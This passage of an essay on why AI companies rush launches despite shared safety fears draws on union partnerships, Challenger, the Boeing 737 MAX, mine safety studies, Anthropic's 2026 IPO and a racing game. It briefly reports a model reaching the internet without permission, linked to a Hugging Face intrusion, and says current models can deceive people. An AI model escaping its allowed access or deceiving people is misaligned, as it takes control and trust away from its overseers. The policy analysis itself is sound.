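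| Limited release, then full launch after six weeks | $80 million | 0.55% | $135 million | $630 million |

The limited release is better for both of them than the three-week compromise because it loses less money and carries less risk. They can see this without giving way on principle if they notice that most of the early profit comes from a few customers and most of the danger comes from everyone else. OpenAI's staged release of Astra had a similar structure.

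However, launching on Monday is the cheapest option for the company, at $100 million against $135 million for the limited release. If the head of product can launch without anyone's consent, agreeing to the limited release is a favour to the safety lead. If the safety lead has an agreed right to hold the model back for six weeks, the company's alternative costs $250 million, and it will prefer the limited release. The two cases have the same facts and shared goal, and differ only in the safety lead's power to delay.

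The clever solution also leaves part of the dispute unresolved, because the head of product and the safety lead still have to decide how long the limited phase should last. Each week costs the company about $13 million in profit and lowers the risk by 0.075 percentage points, which is worth $75 million to everyone combined but only $7.5 million to the company. The head of product will therefore want a shorter phase than the safety lead. Giving the testers more computing power might speed up their work and reduce the disagreement, but beyond that point, shortening the phase means accepting more risk.

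The other two processes also matter here. If the head of product suspects that the safety lead asked for six weeks in order to get three, the offer of a limited release will look like a trick. Each also has to persuade their own side to accept the deal. The head of product answers to investors who expect the full revenue this quarter, and the safety lead has colleagues who think the model should never be released.

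### Partnerships between companies and unions

Some employers and unions have tried to build their whole relationship around common goals. One of the most ambitious attempts was Saturn, a car company that General Motors (GM) and the United Auto Workers designed together in the 1980s. GM was losing sales to Japanese small cars, and union members were losing jobs. Saturn's factory in Spring Hill, Tennessee, built its first car in 1990. Union members there shared management posts with GM managers, and part of everyone's pay depended on results.

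Saul Rubinstein and Thomas Kochan studied the factory for more than a decade and described it in *Learning from Saturn* (2001). Customers rated the cars very highly, and Rubinstein found better quality in departments whose union and management partners communicated more. Disputes over production speed continued despite the partnership. In 1991, workers wore armbands during a visit by GM's chairman to protest a push for output that they thought was causing defects.

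Bonuses reached $10,000 a worker in good years but shrank in the late 1990s, when Americans bought fewer small cars. GM chose to build Saturn's second model at a Delaware factory outside the partnership. In 1998 the Spring Hill workers voted by about two to one to keep their special agreement, but five years later they voted overwhelmingly to return to the union's standard GM contract. GM closed the brand in 2010. GM and the union had shared many decisions at Spring Hill about how to build cars, but GM still decided where to invest, which is what Fox meant by negotiation at the margins.

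The partnership at Kaiser Permanente, a large American health insurer and hospital group, has lasted longer. It began in 1997, when Kaiser was losing money and a coalition of its unions was considering a public campaign against it. Kaiser later promised employment security to workers whose jobs changed, and the two sides agreed on bonuses for meeting joint targets.

McKersie and colleagues studied the 2005 negotiations there in *Bargaining Theory Meets Interest-Based Negotiations* (2008). Where the two sides' interests overlapped, they solved problems together and reached terms that satisfied both. Sharper conflicts of interest and disagreements within each side pushed them back to traditional bargaining. This is close to what pluralists would predict, and it happened at an employer whose staff and managers both cared about patients.

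The union coalition split in 2018, and in October 2023 more than 75,000 Kaiser workers went on strike for three days over pay and staffing. They reached a deal the following week. Unitarists might count the strike as a failure of the partnership, but it is also evidence that after 26 years of working with the company, the unions could still refuse terms they disliked.

British employers and unions signed many partnership agreements in the 1990s and early 2000s, and researchers found that these had modest results. David Guest and Riccardo Peccei surveyed managers and employee representatives at about fifty organisations for *Partnership at Work* (2001), and concluded that management usually benefited more. Their sample came from members of an association that promotes employee involvement, so the results probably make partnership look more successful than it was.

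In *Social Partnership Agreements in Britain* (2004), John Kelly compared firms that had partnership agreements and similar firms that did not. He found no clear effect on pay settlements or union membership. In shrinking industries, the partnership firms cut jobs faster than the others, and in growing industries they added jobs faster. Matching firms is better than studying only the partnership firms, but a firm may sign an agreement because it is already in trouble, which would explain some of the job losses.

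### What the successful cases had in common

Both sides needed each other in every case where hostility fell or cooperation lasted. Neither group of boys thought it could move the truck alone, and Kaiser could not easily recover while fighting its unions. Dependence can fade, as it did at Saturn when GM had other factories to use. Mutual dependence is the best-supported condition, although no study described here varied how much the groups needed each other while holding everything else constant.

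Managers and safety staff at an AI company may share a mission without depending on each other equally to pursue it, so the mission may not end their disputes. Safety staff need the company's models and computers to do their work, but managers can release a model without the safety staff's agreement, at least for a while.

The evidence is cleanest for visible progress, because Worchel and his colleagues randomly assigned which groups would succeed. But their groups were strangers who worked together briefly for small sums of money. Worchel suspected that hostile groups could withstand a later failure if they had succeeded together first, but he had not tested this. If he was right, it would help a company to start with safety projects that can show results quickly, such as fixing a known fault, before asking the two sides to agree about a launch.

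Several of these cases involved rules for dividing gains and burdens. The boys split the cost of the film and took turns at the door, and Saturn and Kaiser tied bonuses to agreed targets. Sherif and colleagues noticed that the boys came to judge fairness between the groups as well as between individuals. But nobody compared groups with and without such rules, so the rules may have been as much a result of goodwill as a cause of it. Saturn's workers also found that a bonus formula that pays well in good years can damage relations in bad ones.

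The evidence on independent power is the thinnest. Sherif deliberately made his two groups roughly equal, so his experiment cannot show what happens when one is much stronger. Kaiser's unions kept the ability to strike and their partnership lasted, but Saturn's workers had a union too. Guest and Peccei's finding that managers usually came out ahead and the arithmetic of the launch date both fit the idea that a weak partner gains little, but neither proves it. None of these studies can predict how often safety staff would use a real power to delay launches badly if a company gave it to them.

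## How have other dangerous industries handled pressure against safety?

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol advised NASA not to launch the space shuttle Challenger the next morning. Thiokol made the shuttle's booster rockets, whose joints had rubber O-rings to hold in hot gas. Cold rubber seals more slowly. The forecast for launch time was about 26°F (−3°C), and the engineers had no data from flights with O-rings colder than 53°F (12°C). NASA launched anyway, and Challenger broke apart 73 seconds into the flight, killing all seven people on board.

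Everyone at NASA and its contractor Thiokol wanted the crew to come home, so the Challenger disaster is difficult to reconcile with the idea that a shared goal protects safety. According to testimony from the decision-makers to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, told NASA by telephone that it should not launch below 53°F. George Hardy, of the NASA centre that managed the boosters, said he was appalled by the recommendation but added that he would not launch against the contractor's advice. His colleague Lawrence Mulloy rejected Thiokol's reasoning.

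Thiokol's managers asked for a five-minute break, which lasted half an hour. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, kept arguing against the launch, and Boisjoly recalled that no engineer spoke in favour of it. Jerry Mason, the senior manager in the room, then asked Lund to "take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat". Lund changed his mind, and Thiokol told NASA it could launch. This fits Fox's argument about roles, because Lund moved from an engineer's role to a manager's in a single evening.

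Lund's own explanation to the Commission was that Thiokol had always had to prove to NASA that its rockets were ready to fly, but that night his team was trying to prove that they would fail, and it could not. NASA had asked Boisjoly to quantify his concern, and he could not. He also had to explain why an earlier flight had leaked some gas past a seal at 75°F (24°C). His evidence could not prove that the launch would end in disaster, though it might have been enough to stop the launch if proof of safety had been required.

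### Pressure or routine?

The Commission put much of the blame on pressure from managers. It concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed their advice at NASA's urging, to accommodate a major customer. It also described "unrelenting pressure" from an accelerating flight schedule (Los Angeles Times, 1986) and found that NASA's safety programme had become ineffective. According to *Power to Explore*, a history of the NASA centre that managed the boosters, the Commission's interpretation has dominated discussion of the accident.

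The sociologist Diane Vaughan, whose book on the decision is the subject of Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, thought the managers had gradually come to accept the risk, rather than knowingly gambling with the crew's lives to keep to a schedule. When O-rings came back damaged from earlier flights, engineers and managers studied the damage, found reasons to tolerate it and flew again. Each safe return made the next damaged seal look more normal. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. In her account, pressure to keep flying influenced what people considered an acceptable risk long before the argument about the weather.

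The official record supports much of this. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that managers first failed to recognise the joint as a problem, then failed to fix it, and finally treated it as an acceptable risk. After a seal failed in 1985, NASA formally restricted launches, but Mulloy waived the restriction six times in a row before Challenger. Even Boisjoly had a rationale for continuing launches in warmer weather.

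Vaughan's theory explains well why the shuttle was still flying with a joint that NASA had classed since 1982 as having no backup, but less well why Thiokol changed its advice within half an hour. Mason pointed to tests in which damaged O-rings had still sealed, and said NASA's remarks made little difference to him. Lund said the remarks had made him wonder what he had missed. Both men were explaining themselves after seven deaths, so neither account is conclusive.

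The two explanations call for different remedies. If managers overrode a clear warning, the people giving it needed more power. If the whole team had grown used to the danger, its engineers might also miss the next one, and NASA needed an outsider to review the evidence. NASA's most senior launch officials could have done this, but nobody told them about the engineers' objections. The Commission thought it highly unlikely that they would have launched if they had known all the facts.

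### Boeing's two jobs for one employee

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. On both flights, software called MCAS activated during normal flight and pushed the nose down. Boeing officials had told the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, at least twice that the pilots' manual did not need to mention MCAS because it operated only far outside normal flight.

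The FAA relies on some Boeing employees, called authorised representatives, to check the company's designs on its behalf. AirInsight reported that congressional investigators found this arrangement created conflicts of interest and that representatives had failed to disclose important information to the FAA. According to Business Jet Traveler, one representative raised concerns inside Boeing in 2016 but did not pass them to the FAA, and Boeing did not change the design enough to address them.

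In November 2016, 39% of respondents to an internal Boeing survey said they perceived undue pressure, and 29% were worried about what would happen if they reported it. DeFazio and Larsen, who led the congressional investigation, gave these figures in a letter to colleagues. They also described a supervisor on the 737 MAX assembly line who warned senior managers about schedule pressure and safety in June 2018, four months before the first crash. The pressure may have continued after the crashes. A government watchdog found that the FAA wrote to Boeing in June 2019 and March 2020 about possible undue pressure on staff who acted for the regulator, Claims Journal (2020) reported.

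The survey recorded employees' perceptions, so it cannot show that pressure caused the fault in MCAS. The investigators also blamed poor technical assumptions by Boeing's engineers, which people can make without being rushed. Democratic staff wrote the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*, so its emphasis may partly reflect their politics. The 29% still matters for anyone designing a reporting system, because managers who hear few complaints may conclude that all is well when their staff are afraid to speak.

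Having an outside regulator did not solve the problem of commercial pressure at Boeing. FAA managers overruled their own technical experts "at the behest of Boeing", according to investigators quoted in Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX* (2020). The FAA's experts faced much the same difficulty as Thiokol's engineers.

### Unions and coal mines

Accident inquiries start from a disaster, so they cannot show how often the same pressures do no harm. Researchers have better evidence from coal mining, where many similar mines record their accidents in the same way.

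Morantz (2013), in *Coal Mine Safety*, compared American underground mines with and without unions from 1993 to 2010. Her records covered 2,635 mines, 355 of which had a union for at least part of the period. The main miners' union had safety committees whose members could carry out their own inspections, accompany government inspectors and, in extreme cases, shut down a hazardous section of the mine.

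After adjusting for differences such as a mine's size, age, location and productivity, Morantz found that union mines had 14–32% fewer traumatic injuries, such as fractures and burns, and 29–83% fewer deaths than non-union mines. Union mines also reported about 35% more injuries of other kinds. Morantz thought their miners were probably more willing to report minor or gradual injuries, and she put more trust in the figures for deaths, which are hard for a company to hide.

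Morantz's main difficulty was that mines do not acquire unions at random. Among the 164 mines that gained or lost a union during the period, she found no significant difference in traumatic injuries between years with and without a union, although deaths were much lower in the years with one. She considered these mines unrepresentative because more than half had gone through a major disruption, such as a change of owner, around the same time. She may be right, but the result leaves open the possibility that union mines were safer for some reason she could not measure.

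Studies of the 1970s and 1980s had found no safety benefit from unions, and in Morantz's own data the gap in traumatic injuries became clear only after 1998. The explanation she favors for this delay is that the union needed years to train members to use their powers well. If so, an AI company that gave its safety staff a veto would probably not see the full benefit for some time.

Other economists have come closer to an experiment by comparing workplaces where a union narrowly won an election with those where it narrowly lost. Sojourner and Yang (2015) found that a union's victory led to more government safety inspections, more recorded violations and higher penalties. Li, Rohlin and Singleton (2022), in *Labor Unions and Workplace Safety*, detected no effect on the average accident rate, but found improvement among workplaces with fewer than two accidents a year per 100 full-time workers,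 especially in manufacturing and where the union represented more people. Sojourner (2014), in *Effects of Unionization on Workplace Safety*, could not tell whether unions had little effect on deaths or the data were too noisy to show an effect.

These results cast doubt on the idea that inspections alone made union mines safer. Morantz also found that although inspectors were stricter at union mines, this difference was much smaller at larger mines, while the union safety advantage was greatest at the largest ones. That suggests the miners' own committees contributed to safety. But Morantz did not compare committees that could close a section with committees that could not, so she could not isolate the effect of the power to stop work.

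### Who should appoint a safety committee?

In 1995 Barry Reilly and colleagues used a 1990 national survey of British workplaces to study whether injury rates depended on who chose the safety committee. They compared 432 private manufacturing sites and estimated that those where unions chose all the employee members had less than half the injuries of those where managers handled safety alone. Government safety officials cited the result widely, and the TUC, Britain's union federation, used it in *The Union Effect*.

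Nichols, Walters and Tasiran (2004), in *The Relation between Arrangements for Health and Safety and Injury Rates*, tried to reproduce the result from the same survey. The table gives both sets of estimates for managers acting alone and for committees that dealt only with health and safety.

| Who handles safety | Injuries per 1,000 employees, Reilly and colleagues | Injuries per 1,000 employees, Nichols and colleagues |
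|---|---|---|
| Managers alone | 10.6 | 5.1 |
| Committee, unions choose all employee members | 4.9 | 4.5 |
| Committee, unions choose some employee members | 7.2 | 4.8 |
| Committee, unions choose no employee members | 5.7 | 4.1 |

None of the differences in the last column was statistically significant. The original model had 42 variables for only 432 workplaces, so small changes in the sample could change the result. People who cited the study rarely mentioned that, even in the original figures, committees without union members did almost as well as those with only union members.

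When Nichols and colleagues grouped all forms of consultation together, they estimated 2.9 injuries per 1,000 employees with consultation and 3.4 where managers acted alone. The difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. In a later survey from 1998, they found a larger benefit (26 injuries against 36), but only after correcting for how a workplace's union and injury record may affect whether it has a committee. They concluded that safety should not be left to managers alone, but that the evidence supported nothing more specific. The evidence therefore gives AI companies a modest reason to consult staff about safety, but almost no guidance on who should choose the staff representatives.

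### Refusing dangerous work

Workers who have the right to refuse a dangerous task can do so without first persuading a committee. All Canadian workers have this right when they have reason to believe that work is dangerous to themselves or others, according to CCOHS's *Health and Safety Legislation in Canada*, a guide from the national centre for workplace safety. Ontario's law is worded more narrowly. The Government of Ontario's *The right to refuse work* describes a right to refuse work that endangers the worker or "another worker". The worker first reports to a supervisor, and if the two cannot agree, a government inspector decides.

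It is hard to say how many injuries this right prevents, because it covers nearly everyone in a province at once, so there is no similar group of workers without it to compare them with. Accident rates in Canada have fallen since the country's first modern safety law in 1972, but Foster, Cake and Barnetson (2022) note in *Profits First, Safety Second* that work still injures hundreds of thousands of people a year. They doubt that the wider Canadian system, which relies on employers and workers to sort out hazards between themselves, is effective.

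Refusing unsafe work also carries a personal risk. After one Alberta worker refused two tasks, his employer moved him to a site with very different hours, and he complained that the move was punishment. A government officer found that the law protected only one of the refusals and ruled against him. He had to appeal to the province's labour board to get the ruling overturned. Few people would go through this over a danger they were unsure about, and most warnings about new technology are uncertain.

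### Reporting without punishment

Aviation has tried to make it less risky for people to report safety problems. In December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a hill near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. A United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same hill six weeks earlier after misunderstanding the same kind of instruction. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's pilots.

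In 1976 the FAA and NASA set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which lets pilots, controllers and others report mistakes and hazards in confidence. They report to NASA, which has no power to punish them and removes their names. The FAA normally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the person reported it within ten days. NASA has received more than two million reports and uses them to issue warnings.

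The reports cannot show how common a hazard is, because people choose whether to send them. Nobody knows how many accidents the warnings have prevented. Flying has become much safer since 1976, but engines, navigation and training have also improved. NASA also has no authority to ground an aircraft. In November 2018, after the first 737 MAX crash, an American captain used NASA's reporting system to complain that the plane's manual was inadequate. Airlines kept flying the plane until after the second crash the following March.

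### Protection at nuclear plants

Since 1978, US law has protected nuclear workers who raise safety concerns. An employer who punishes them may have to reinstate them with back pay, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses the plants, can fine the company separately. Workers can also take a concern to the regulator without telling their managers.

The Millstone plant in Connecticut shows how weak this protection was and what it took to enforce it. In 1992 George Galatis, an engineer there, objected that the plant was moving used fuel in a way that shortened refuelling shutdowns but broke the terms of its licence. His managers resisted for years, and colleagues who raised concerns suffered retaliation, although the law was by then well established. By 1996, after Galatis's story had appeared on the cover of *Time*, all three reactors were shut. The regulator barred the owner from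 restarting any reactor until it had hired independent monitors to oversee how it handled staff concerns. Two reactors eventually reopened.

Millstone is only one case, and because the same law covers every American plant, nobody can compare protected workers with similar unprotected ones. But Millstone does show a regulator making the treatment of objectors a condition of doing business. The owner could not treat retaliation as a minor expense while its reactors stood idle. David Robinson has called for AI companies to run like nuclear plants, and they could adopt similar arrangements, but a company that did so alone would have no regulator to keep it shut if it retaliated against staff.

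### Authority and independence

The power to stop work was not enough to prevent the two disasters. Hardy had said that NASA would not launch without Thiokol's agreement, so Thiokol could have stopped the Challenger launch, but that power lay with managers who depended on NASA for business. Boeing's authorised representatives acted for the regulator but worked for the company whose designs they were checking. Members of the mine committees, by contrast, had a union's support and a contract that let them close part of a mine.

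Independence from production therefore seems the feature most worth copying, followed closely by authority to stop work. This ranking rests on thin evidence from two disasters and a study of mines that could not separate the effects of the committees' different powers. Outside regulation helped at Millstone but failed at Boeing, where FAA managers sided with the company against their own experts. A regulator that depends on a company's staff for information may need as much protection from commercial pressure as the staff do.

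### How far does the comparison with AI go?

Miners who close a dangerous tunnel are protecting their own lives, whereas a safety lead at an AI company is mostly trying to protect strangers. This difference affects how people use their power. Schauf and Schoonjans (2022), in *Better Safe than Sorry*, studied toxic waste at American industrial sites after close union elections between 1991 and 2020. Treating waste on site can reduce pollution, but it also means more dangerous work for employees. Sites where the union won did significantly less on-site recycling, treatment and burning of waste for energy. This alone does not mean they polluted more, since they may have produced less waste or sent it elsewhere. But it fits the worry that a union will put its members' safety ahead of the neighbours' when the two conflict.

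The engineers in the Challenger and Boeing cases are closer to AI staff, because they also worried mainly about other people. It helped them that everyone agreed what an accident would look like. At an AI company, managers and staff may disagree about whether the disaster that staff fear is possible at all.

AI companies' safety records are also much harder to learn from than those of the thousands of mines that Morantz compared over 18 years. If each launch of an AI model carried a 1% chance of catastrophe, a company would still have a 37% chance of getting through 100 launches without one. Safeguards that halved each launch's risk would raise that chance to 61%. A clean record would therefore be weak evidence that the safeguards worked, and it could encourage the kind of complacency that Vaughan described at NASA.

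Near misses are easier to count. When a model reaches the internet without permission, staff can record it even if no harm follows, as an OpenAI team did two months before the Hugging Face intrusion became public. A confidential, industry-wide system could pass such warnings between companies. The pilots in 1974 had no such system. But pilots at different airlines fly the same aircraft and lose little by sharing their mistakes, while a report about an unreleased model might reveal a company's plans to its rivals. The person reporting would also be easier to identify, because only a few people may have seen the model misbehave.

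## Why does a company that shares its staff's fears still hurry?

The rivalry that would make AI companies wary of sharing near-miss reports also pushes them to release models quickly. The money at stake grew sharply in 2026. Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of the year, up from $1.2 billion in the same period of 2025, according to the L.A. Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026). Israel National News' *From record IPO to market surge* (2026) put Anthropic's third-quarter revenue at about $16.96 billion, 47% more than in the second quarter.

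Growth this fast makes delay expensive. If launching a model six weeks late delayed all later growth by six weeks, a company growing by 47% a quarter would earn about a sixth less in each later quarter. For Anthropic, that would be nearly $3 billion of its third-quarter revenue. The actual loss could be smaller, because older models would keep selling, or larger, because some customers would switch to a rival and stay.

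Customers seem to switch between AI companies. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, his analysis of the company's prospectus, Mowshowitz judges that Anthropic struggled against OpenAI in the third quarter, partly because people disliked several of Anthropic's models and OpenAI's Astra was impressive. Anthropic also depends heavily on a few large buyers. Five customers supplied a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of the year, according to *Οι 240.000 λέξεις της Anthropic που τρομάζουν τους επενδυτές*, a report by the Greek outlet newmoney.

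### Paying for chips in advance

Anthropic has plenty of cash. Mowshowitz found that it held $112.4 billion at the end of June, plus $19.3 billion in short-term investments. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports that its adjusted operating income, a rough measure of profit, was $1.6 billion for the half-year. The company also reported a net loss of about $80 billion, but about $72 billion of that came from accounting charges, mostly because the company's rising value made the notes it had sold to investors worth more.

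Anthropic has committed to spending nearly $900 billion on computing power, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026), though Mowshowitz counts roughly $800 billion. Its contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft require it to pay even for computing power it doesn't use.

Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) reported that Anthropic's agreement with Elon Musk's SpaceXAI will cost about $3.1 billion a month once all the promised capacity is running, which Anthropic expected in December 2026. That comes to about $37 billion a year, more than Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026. Anthropic signed contracts like this one because it expected to grow, and now it needs that growth to pay for them. During a slowdown it could give the spare chips to its safety researchers,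 but the chips would then bring in no money to cover the bill.

### What Anthropic told its investors

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, making it the first frontier developer to list on a stock exchange. It sold them at $83, and they closed that day at $97.17, which valued the company at about $1.8 trillion on a fully diluted basis (counting all the shares it may still have to issue), according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). That is about fifty times its revenue over the previous twelve months, so investors are mostly paying for growth that hasn't happened yet. Their expectations can change quickly. After the company briefed prospective buyers on its finances in October, they cut their estimates of its value from as much as $2 trillion to $1.4–1.5 trillion.

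But these shareholders cannot order the company to hurry. A single share held for the founders carries 50.1% of the vote on ordinary matters, no matter how many new shares the company issues. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, which must balance its shareholders' interests against the responsible development of AI. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested in June that this could lead some investors to pay less for the stock.

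Anthropic's investors have influence mainly because the company may want more of their money, rather than because they overrule reluctant executives. Amodei told CNBC that he would like the company to borrow at some point, and lenders can refuse or charge more if growth stalls. Several investors that bought shares before the listing, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, also rent it computing power or make the chips, so they profit from its growth as both shareholders and suppliers. The seven founders also have a great deal at stake, since together they own about 10% of the company, a share worth nearly $150 billion at the offer price.

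In its prospectus, Anthropic calls developing AI for the benefit of humanity its "Company Purpose" and warns that it may not achieve it. It also acknowledges that competitive pressure or very fast growth could pull it away from its mission, newmoney reported. According to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, the company said its models might develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* quoted Wharton professor David Hsu, who thought Anthropic was asking investors to fund a race while admitting that safety might not keep up.

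Companies list every risk they can think of in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so these warnings are weaker evidence than an admission would be. The business plan is more revealing. On Mowshowitz's reading, it depends on recursive self-improvement, which means using AI to build better AI, and Anthropic claims that it will lose to its rivals without it. He also concluded that the company would accept outside evaluators on its own but would slow down only if the whole industry did. The second part was a little too strong, because Amodei announced on 30 November, in a post quoted in Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks.

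OpenAI has not yet listed, but its president, Greg Brockman, believes it will be ready to by 2027, The Paypers reported. In October, according to a Reuters source, OpenAI had told investors that its annualised revenue was $50 billion and that it expected $70 billion by the end of the year. OpenAI declined to comment. It was also cutting prices for its cheaper models and trying to secure investors' money before Anthropic's listing. OpenAI therefore had good reason not to let its best model look second-rate, although it still held back GPT-6.1 Astra that autumn.

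### A game between two companies

An invented game shows how two companies could both fear a disaster and both hurry anyway. Each chooses to go slowly or to hurry without knowing what the other will do.

| Choices | Profit | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Both go slowly | 10 each | 1% |
| Only one hurries | 14 for the one that hurries, 3 for the other | 3% |
| Both hurry | 8 each | 5% |

Let H be the loss each company assigns to a disaster, in the same units as the profits. Each company subtracts its expected loss, the chance of disaster times H, from its profit.

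If the rival goes slowly, a company can expect 10 − 0.01H by also going slowly, or 14 − 0.03H by hurrying. Hurrying earns 4 more but adds two percentage points of risk, so going slowly is better only if 0.02H is greater than 4, or H is above 200.

If the rival hurries, going slowly gives 3 − 0.03H and hurrying gives 8 − 0.05H. Hurrying again adds two percentage points of risk, but the extra profit is now 5, so going slowly is better only if H is above 250. The next table shows what a company can expect at three values of H.

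| H | Both go slowly | It hurries, rival goes slowly | It goes slowly, rival hurries | Both hurry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9 | 11 | 0 | 3 |
| 225 | 7.75 | 7.25 | −3.75 | −3.25 |
| 300 | 7 | 5 | −6 | −7 |

When H is 100, each company does better by hurrying, whatever the other does. Both end up with 3, although each would get 9 if both went slowly. The same happens at any value of H below 200. Both companies would prefer that they both go slowly, but this shared goal doesn't stop them from hurrying. Trust doesn't stop them either, because a company that is certain its rival will go slowly gains most by hurrying. To slow them down, something has to change the payoffs. At H = 100, a fine of more than 3 for hurrying would be enough.

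When H is between 200 and 250, each company wants to go slowly if the other does and to hurry if the other hurries. A shared goal then works if each is confident enough that the other will go slowly. The confidence needed falls as H rises. At 225, a company should go slowly if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to do the same. At 210 it needs to be more than 80% sure, and at 240 more than 20%.

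When both companies put H above 250, a shared goal is sufficient on its own, because each cares enough about avoiding disaster to go slowly regardless. If one puts H at 300 and the other at 100, the careful company goes slowly, the other hurries, and the chance of disaster is 3%. The careful company has lowered that chance by two percentage points, but its rival gets most of the profit.

### Why a frightened company may still act as if H were low

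If the profits in the table are all a company will ever earn for its shareholders, they would lose at most 14 in a disaster that destroyed it. A company run purely for them would therefore never put the loss from a disaster near 200. To reach that figure, the people in charge have to count harm to outsiders, or to themselves as human beings rather than as owners. Anthropic's founders have the votes to do this.

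If Amodei puts the chance of AI destroying humanity at 10% or more, his own H should be very large, and the game suggests he would go slowly whatever OpenAI did. He has not gone slowly, perhaps because he does not act on his stated beliefs, or because he feels obliged to run the company on a lower H than his own. He may also think that Anthropic's haste adds much less than two percentage points to the risk, because others would build the same systems anyway. If one company's haste added only half a point, the thresholds would rise from 200 and 250 to 800 and 1,000.

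This last possibility makes crowded races more dangerous, since each company can tell itself that its own contribution is small. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman reached a similar result with a more general model in *Racing to the precipice* (2016). In their model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. A team's speed depends on its skill and on how much it skimps on safety, and the chance of disaster depends on how much the winner skimped. Adding teams can raise that chance, especially when skimping on safety helps a team more than skill does.

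They also included enmity, which is how much a team minds if someone else wins. A team that does not mind at all takes every precaution, because another team's safe victory is as good as its own. At the highest level of enmity, losing is as bad as a disaster. Managers who appeal to a shared goal usually mean something less demanding than zero enmity. Two companies may both want safe AI for everyone, but to have no enmity, each would also have to be content for the other to build it.

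Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that danger rises as teams learn more about one another's capabilities. A company that discovers how far behind it is also learns how much safety it must give up to catch up. This is consistent with the value of assurance in the two-company game, where a company learns that its rival is going slowly and can therefore slow down too. An inspector would therefore help most by confirming how carefully a company works without revealing how good its models are.

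That kind of inspection is difficult from a distance. *Who gets to set AI's speed?* in The New Indian Express points out that a data centre training a successor model looks the same from outside as one answering questions about recipes. Amodei proposes to address this by putting evaluators inside each company.

### Staying at the frontier to have influence

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei accepts that commercial incentives can cause "a race to the bottom". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), a fuller defence of Anthropic's strategy, he argues that a careful company can start a "race to the top" by publishing safety methods that others copy and attracting people who want to work responsibly. He asks candidates who choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down why. Once a few have done so, he writes, those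 companies almost always take more interest in the practice.

Some recent evidence supports this. After Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators in September, Altman promised the same for OpenAI within a day, according to Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026). But admitting evaluators is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up a lead. The hiring story is also Amodei's own account, and nobody has measured how much of the industry's safety work exists because Anthropic set an example.

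Amodei concedes the main objection, that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. He adds in a footnote that the race to the top still works, though less powerfully, for a company that is not in the lead. So a careful company could fall back to a close second and keep some of its influence. How much it would keep is a factual question, and Anthropic has an obvious interest in concluding that it would not keep enough.

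To put the argument in terms of the game, suppose a careful company that joins the race persuades its rival to adopt better safeguards, so that the chance of disaster when both hurry is 2.5% instead of 5%. If the rival is hurrying anyway, joining it lowers the risk from 3% to 2.5%, and no value of H would make the careful company go slowly. The more it feared disaster, the more it would want to hurry. But if its influence reduced the chance of disaster when both hurry only to 4%, joining would raise the risk from 3% to 4%, and the company should go slowly if H were above 500.

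Executives and staff who both fear AI may still disagree about whether their own company's haste makes a disaster more or less likely, so agreeing that AI is dangerous doesn't settle their argument. Evidence could narrow the disagreement, but the people best placed to gather it work for companies that profit from the conclusion that haste reduces the risk.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei about commercial incentives but notes that Anthropic is winning the race it proposes to slow. He asks whether the industry should police itself at all. Outside rules would at least reduce the need to trust a company to use its lead well. A company that wanted that trust could say in advance how large a lead it needed and what would make it give some of it up.

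### Learning from stronger models

Executives also argue that safety researchers need capable models to study. Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time could not deceive people or act in the world in any coherent way. He compares studying alignment risks in those models to experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology, but calls today's models an "almost endless gold mine of insight".

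This argument is reasonable about the past, though companies could have used even weak models to develop tests and safeguards. It supports building strong models more than releasing them, because a company can learn a good deal without a launch, as Anthropic could from its unreleased "Model 2". Companies can't learn some things from internal testing, such as how criminals will try to misuse a model that millions of people can access, but they can learn much of this from a small release.

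The argument also weakens as models improve. If researchers can learn so much from current models, the company has less reason to build the next one before they finish studying these. Amodei himself believes that having an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability, and using it for alignment work, could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

### If we stop, others won't

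Amodei's remaining argument is that someone else, perhaps an authoritarian government, would build powerful AI anyway. He writes that a pause is infeasible and undesirable, and that authoritarian states must not build such AI first. The Irish Times noted that Chinese start-ups have produced competitive models, which gives the worry some basis.

The argument that rivals "would go ahead anyway" is partly self-fulfilling when applied to American companies. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all expressed support for Amodei's September proposal. If each of them would go slowly provided the others did, then they go ahead when they lack enough assurance that the others will slow down too. Each company therefore has a reason to seek an agreement before it gives up and hurries.

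China is a harder case because the two sides trust each other less and have fewer ways to check on each other. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, thinks China is so far behind that American companies could slow down without losing their lead. If so, the threat from China would justify keeping some lead, but not going as fast as possible. But people disagree about how large the lead is, and whoever is behind can catch up quickly by copying.

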